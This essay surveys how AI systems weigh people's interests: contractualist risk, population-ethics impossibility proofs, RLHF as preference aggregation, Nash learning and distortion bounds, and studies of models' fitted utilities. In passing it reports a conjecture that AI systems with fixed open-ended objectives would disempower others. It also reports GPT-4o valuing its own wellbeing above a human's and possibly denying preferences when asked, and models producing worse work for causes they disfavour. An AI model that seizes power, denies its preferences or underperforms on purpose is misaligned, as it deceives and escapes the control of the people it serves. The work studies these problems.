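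In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) asks instead whether the victim's identity is already settled, even if nobody knows it. He compares two cases from Michael Otsuka. In the first, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian, out of forty million, who has a certain genetic predisposition. That person already faces certain death, so Steuwer counts their complaint in full. In the second, a truly random roulette wheel picks the victim, so each person has only one forty-millionth of a complaint against death. On this view, Zeta's complaint counts in full whether or not the glass is opaque. But an AI usually can't tell whether an accident is random or just hard to predict. Rüger doubts that physical chances exist, and if they don't, every victim's identity is already settled and Steuwer's view becomes almost as restrictive as the ex post one.

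Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, would judge by expectations when people's claims don't conflict and by results when we know that they do. This fits the vaccines, but policies last a long time, and their victims become known while they are in force. Jones's claim came into conflict with the viewers' only after the station had adopted its policy.

The argument from risk also depends on everyone sharing the risk. If such accidents happen only to the station's thousand engineers, each engineer expects to lose 1,000/1,000 = 1 in return for a gain of 0.01, and so refuses. Fewer policies will have everyone's support as an AI gets better at predicting who will be hurt.

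### When the AI's choices affect who will exist

All these arguments assume a fixed set of people, but an AI that allocates medical care or plans for future decades will affect who is born. Unanimity gives little guidance on such choices, because someone who exists under only one policy has no level of wellbeing under the other to compare.

The AI could add up the wellbeing of whoever exists. A million people at a level of 100 have a total of 100 million, and 200 million people at a level of 1 have twice that, so the AI would prefer the larger population, whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit named this the *repugnant conclusion*. It resembles the transmitter room, since small goods in many lives outweigh great goods in fewer. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same pattern in arguments for *longtermism*, the view that we should often put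 the far future first. These arguments rely on adding up small expected gains to huge numbers of future people, a step that sceptics about aggregation have reason to reject.

An AI that maximises the average would rather add 10,000 tortured people than a million people at a level of 90. If there are already a million people at a level of 100, adding the million at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding the 10,000 tortured people at −100 lowers it only to about 98.

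No complete ranking avoids every such problem. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents several proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the simplest of which uses four conditions. With illustrative numbers, they are:

- *Quality.* Some population with very high welfare, say a million people at 100, is at least as good as any population at a very low level, say 2.
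- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse. A million people at 101 together with 300 million at 1 is therefore at least as good as a million at 100.
- *Inequality aversion.* If enough people are at the bottom, putting everyone at some level in between is at least as good. Suppose this holds for 301 million people at 1.5.
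- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two equal populations have the same size, the one with higher welfare is better. So 301 million people at 2 is better than 301 million at 1.5.

Together, the last three intuitions imply that 301 million people at 2 is better than a million at 100, which contradicts the first. Letting the AI learn its objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because the people giving the feedback hold the same conflicting intuitions.

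Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a powerful system while people disagree so much, and proposes giving the AI an uncertain objective instead. The AI could, for example, leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. It must leave at least two pairs in the circle unranked, because if there were only one, its ranking would follow from the others by transitivity.

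The other option is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one condition has a probability of 25 per cent or more of being broken. For a circle of n comparisons, that threshold is 1/n.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain objectives won't unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture.

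The AI still has to act when its objective doesn't settle which option is better. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or keep looking for a clearly better option, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Even doing nothing affects who will be born. If the AI instead gives each candidate objective a utility function and maximises the probability-weighted average of those functions, it has a complete ranking again and must break at least one of the four conditions.

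## How do current AI systems weigh the people they learn from?

Language models already learn from many people, usually without anyone choosing how much each person counts. Developers first train a model to continue text, then adjust it with human judgements, most often by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey research on this process in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and argue that when annotators really disagree, fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences.

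### From comparisons to one score

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that an annotator picks response A over response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

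The formula doesn't include who made each choice. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the fit is the same whether every annotator leans slightly towards A or 60 of them always want A and 40 never do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

The last stage of training can magnify a small majority. Developers train the model to maximise its expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, this multiplies each response's original probability by e^(k·r), where r is the response's score and k grows as the penalty shrinks, and then rescales the results. Suppose responses A and B start out equally likely and A wins 60 per cent of comparisons. The gap between their scores is the logarithm of 1.5, so with k = 10 the model becomes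 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to produce A as B. It then produces B less than 2 per cent of the time, although B won 40 per cent of comparisons.

### Ranking by Borda score

Suppose that the reward model can give every response any score it likes, and that it has unlimited data. It then ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn rival. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

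1. Raising A's score a little makes the data more likely if A wins more often than the model predicts, and less likely if A wins less often.
2. At the best fit, neither a rise nor a fall can help. A's average win rate against random rivals must therefore equal the average of σ(r(A) − r(B)) over those rivals B.
3. The first average is A's Borda score. The second rises with r(A), and every response faces the same pool of rivals. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

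An option's Borda score depends on which other options are in the pool. In the table below, A leads at first, but adding a near-copy of C puts B ahead, because B does better than A against C.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Score with a near-copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 50% | **55%** | 53% |
| B | 40% | – | 65% | 52.5% | **57%** |
| C | 50% | 35% | – | 42.5% | 45% |

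Dividing utilities by their standard deviation had the same defect when the opera was on twice. Duplicates are common here because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. If C and its copy share one weight, A is ahead again. The designers then have to decide how to measure similarity between responses.

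Some developers replace individual choices with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority vote.

### Strong and weak preferences

Neither rule adds up utilities. Suppose 60 per cent of people gain 1 unit of utility from getting response A instead of response B, and the other 40 per cent gain 5 from getting B instead of A. If everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward. But for every hundred people, switching from A to B would lower the majority's total utility by 60 and raise the minority's by 200.

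Inconsistent answers can help show how strongly people care. Suppose each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, so they pick A over B with probability σ(β · gap), where the gap is their utility for A minus their utility for B, and β measures how reliably they follow their preferences. People who hardly care which option they get then answer almost at random.

| β | Majority members who pick A | Minority members who pick A | A's overall share |
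|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 8% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.7% | 44% |
| 2 | 88% | under 0.1% | 53% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 60% |

B wins, as the sum requires, only when β is below about 1.6. More reliable annotators therefore make the result worse. The model also relies on a common unit of utility, set by how consistently people choose, so someone who reads carefully and always spots the better response counts as caring more than someone in a hurry.

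Even when people answer inconsistently, the data may not reveal a strong minority preference. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 per cent of people slightly prefer one option, by a gap of 1, and 30 per cent strongly prefer the other. With β = 1, the first option wins about 51 per cent of comparisons, however much the minority loses. The data would look the same if everybody preferred the first option by about 0.05.

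### Reversing a unanimous preference

Real reward models have to score responses that no annotator has seen, so they learn a general function of a response's features instead of setting each response's score separately. This restriction can undo the good properties of Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues present a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. It shows that with Bradley–Terry and many similar methods, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

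For example, suppose each response has a score for formality and one for accuracy. Sixty per cent of annotators like formality a lot and accuracy a little, with a utility of 10 × formality + accuracy. The other 40 per cent value accuracy equally but dislike formality just as strongly as the first group likes it, with a utility of −10 × formality + accuracy. The annotators compare every pair of responses and make no mistakes.

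| Response | Formality | Accuracy | Borda score | Best-fitting linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal letter | 10 | 5 | 60% | 0.35 |
| Memo | 1 | 0 | 53% | 0.05 |
| Draft | 0 | 5 | 27% | −0.11 |
| Corrected draft | 0 | 6 | 60% | −0.13 |

Every annotator prefers the corrected draft to the draft, and with unrestricted scores it would tie for first place, but the linear reward puts it last. The letter is ten times as formal as the memo, yet each beats the draft 60 per cent of the time, so a fixed reward per unit of formality can't explain why the memo does so well. The fit improves if the reward also counts the memo's low accuracy in its favour. The best formula is about 0.046 × formality − 0.022 × accuracy, which penalises accuracy even though all the annotators want it.

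Large reward models learn their features as well as the weights on them, so the linear case is a simplification. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that the failure also occurs with richer families of reward functions. Their result doesn't show how often the failure occurs in practice.

### Distortion and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues measure how much welfare such methods can lose. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means the learned policy may achieve only half the attainable average utility. They assume everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same β. Since distortion is a ratio, it also requires a meaningful zero on each person's utility scale.

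Unlike standard training, *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no reward model. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the policy always gives that response. Otherwise, it may have to choose at random. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time and C beats A 70 per cent of the time. The Nash policy then gives B half the time, and A and C a quarter of the time each.

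In practice, developers train such a policy by making it compete with versions of itself. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists more than ten methods of this kind and contrasts them with IPO, an earlier method that trains a policy against one fixed opponent and so offers no guarantee against a stronger one.

The bounds below are for large β and unlimited data. The second column covers the usual case, where the policy must stay close to the original model.

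| Method | Policy free to change | Policy kept close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, standard training can have unlimited distortion even at a fixed β, while the bound on Nash learning's distortion still holds.

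Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a compact proof of the bound for Nash learning:

1. Let u be a person's utility for a response from the Nash policy and v their utility for one from the best policy. The person's *margin* is the probability of picking the first minus the probability of picking the second.
2. Let m = (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1), the margin when u = 1 and v = 0. By comparing the curve of margins with two straight lines, we can show that the margin is never more than (β/2) · u − m · v.
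3. The Nash policy doesn't lose to any rival on average, so the average margin is at least 0. If W is the average utility of the Nash policy and W* that of the best policy, then (β/2) · W − m · W* is at least 0.
4. W*/W is therefore at most β/(2m).

The limit is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. With β = 5, people choosing between a perfect response and a worthless one pick the perfect one more than 99 per cent of the time, yet the policy may achieve only 39 per cent of the attainable welfare.

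Gölz and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst-case guarantee than Nash learning when each person provides only one comparison. But Nash learning follows majorities. When 60 per cent of comparisons favour A over B, it always gives A, however much the people who preferred B would have gained from it.

### What the sign estimator changes

Aouad and colleagues calculate how much each person counts in standard training, assuming that utilities are linear in a response's features and that the differences between paired responses follow a bell curve. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted sum of people's utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but nobody chose the weights. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first response of a pair. The weight is 0.25 for someone who picks at random and about 0.01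 for someone who is 99 per cent sure of each choice.

They conclude that standard training ignores the people who care most, but their formula seems to imply a milder effect. If someone is already very decisive, multiplying all their utilities by ten cuts their weight to about a tenth, so their influence levels off instead of disappearing. In this special case, standard training treats decisive people much as if it had divided each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the method that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defended as giving everyone an equal say.

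Their *sign estimator* looks for the reward function that agrees with as many of the observed choices as possible, instead of maximising the likelihood of the data. They prove that with enough data this ranks responses by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, because the response that wins most comparisons then has the higher average utility. For example, if half the population prefers A by 4 and the other half prefers B by 2, A is better by 1 on average. With β = 1, A wins 98 per cent of comparisons in the first group and 12 per cent in the second, or 55 per cent overall.

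In a test with language models that imitated real survey respondents, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°. It also reduced disagreement with the simulated population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent of comparisons. The test did not impose symmetry. But the sign estimator doesn't fix the problem in the example with the 70 and 30 per cent, where preferences are lopsided. It still chooses the first option, because that option wins 51 per cent of the comparisons.

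### Asking each person more than once

If a population splits evenly between two responses, one comparison per person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or half strongly prefer each response. A second, similar choice between the same two kinds of response can distinguish these cases, because indifferent people will give matching answers about half the time and people with strong views almost always will. Halpern and colleagues report two recent results, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, showing that two comparisons per person are enough to determine how all types of preference are distributed in the population if utilities are linear in known features and some further conditions hold.

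The developers could then maximise the sum of people's utilities, their product, or the utility of the worst-off person. But they would also have to change the training method. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound of about β/2 still applies to standard training and Nash learning even when each person answers several questions, because both methods ignore which answers came from the same person.

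### Protecting the worst-off group

Other methods model groups separately. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits separate reward models for different groups and trains the policy to raise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest.

Brodkey and colleagues avoid some conflicts between groups by training one policy that gives people different responses depending on their group memberships, which may overlap. Within each group, no single fixed policy should be much more popular than the trained one. The data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. On average, the worst-served group got about 93 per cent of what the best single policy for it would have provided, compared with 78 per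 cent under Nash learning (distortions of 1.08 and 1.28).

This works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. When a decision affects everyone, somebody has to choose the weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) do so openly in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They estimate each person's utility function separately, cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum, and maximise that sum subject to limits on how much anyone may lose.

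We can apply their approach to the earlier example, in which 60 per cent of people gain 1 from A and 40 per cent gain 5 from B. Like Wojtowicz and colleagues, we measure gains and losses against a random choice between the options.

| Rule | How often the AI chooses B | Each majority member | Each minority member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | 100% | −0.5 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| Nobody may lose more than 0.2 | 70% | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.28 |
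| Maximise the position of the worst-off | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers require a common scale, and people can give their own preferences more weight by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the AI can remove the incentive to exaggerate by taking a simple vote on each choice, but the votes don't record how strongly people feel.

### Exchange rates between lives

The methods so far show what training should produce in theory, but researchers can also infer weights from a finished model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, choose between pairs of statements about the world by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that simply favoured the first option would count as indifferent. They fitted a utility to each of 500 outcomes. The largest models' preferences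 formed a cycle in less than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes tested.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people who were saved and their nationality. For each country they fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a · ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, and then looked for the numbers at which two countries' curves gave equal utilities. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, traded about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In a similar comparison of religions, it traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

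"Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes in wording, labels and context, so they are unlikely to be an accident of phrasing. Any one exchange rate could still be far off, even with a strong correlation over a varied list of outcomes, and each rate also depends on how well the logarithmic curve fits.

As a remedy, they propose retraining a model to match a citizens' assembly. In their trial, language models played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data, and the share of votes for each option served as the training target. The retraining reduced political bias, but vote shares, like annotators' comparisons, don't measure how strong people's preferences are.

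### Whether the fitted utilities guide behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the first part of this work on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They asked the models about religions, countries, animal species and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. This confirms that the models' choices are orderly, but it doesn't show that newer models share GPT-4o's exchange rates.

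They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, they promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund one outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

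| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version | Clear improvement (of 28 model–task pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 0 |
| Added appeal to make an effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The models did worse work when success was tied to a harmful cause. Judges preferred that work to work with no cause attached only 40.5 per cent of the time. So the models could vary the quality of their work and the judges could detect the difference, but the fitted utilities had no measurable effect on quality.

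This is good evidence that the models don't pursue the exchange rates as goals in everything they do. It is weaker evidence about a model asked to allocate ambulances, because that task is much more like the original questions than writing an essay is. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did other tasks.

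### Which of Harsanyi's premises hold

Reward learning assumes, as Harsanyi did, that each person has a utility function. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that one person may hold several priorities that conflict. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare a thousand strangers or their own mother may have no settled answer, but if an annotator has to choose, the recorded choice won't show this. Other priorities apply to a whole policy rather than a single case. A person who wants harm to fall evenly on different groups can't say whom to spare in one case without knowing what happens in the rest.

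Even if people have utility functions, comparing responses doesn't fully reveal them, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose everyone values three responses at 1, 0.9 and 0, and picks the worse of any two 10 per cent of the time, whatever the gap. A reward model trained on these choices scores the middle response exactly halfway between the other two. It then ranks a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best response and a 40 per cent chance of the worst above getting the middle response for certain, although everyone would prefer the middle response. Reward learning can therefore violate unanimous preferences about gambles even when it ranks the responses themselves correctly.

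Whether the AI maximises expected utility depends on the training method. A policy that only maximises the reward model's score does. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can make the policy strictly prefer a mixture of two responses to either one, which no expected-utility maximiser does. Nash learning has the same effect when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices between gambles came closer to maximising expected utility, so the finished models may fit Harsanyi's premise better than the methods that trained them.

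The logarithmic curves conflict with unanimity if they also govern choices between gambles. Suppose a hundred people from one country are in danger. An AI can either save 11 of them, chosen at random, or toss a coin and save all hundred on heads but only one, chosen at random, on tails. It prefers to save the 11, because ln 11 is greater than ½ · ln 100 + ½ · ln 1, or ln 10. Yet each person has an 11 per cent chance of survival under that choice and a 50.5 per cent chance under the coin toss. Unequal weights alone break none of Harsanyi's conditions, though the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life may be the more disturbing result.
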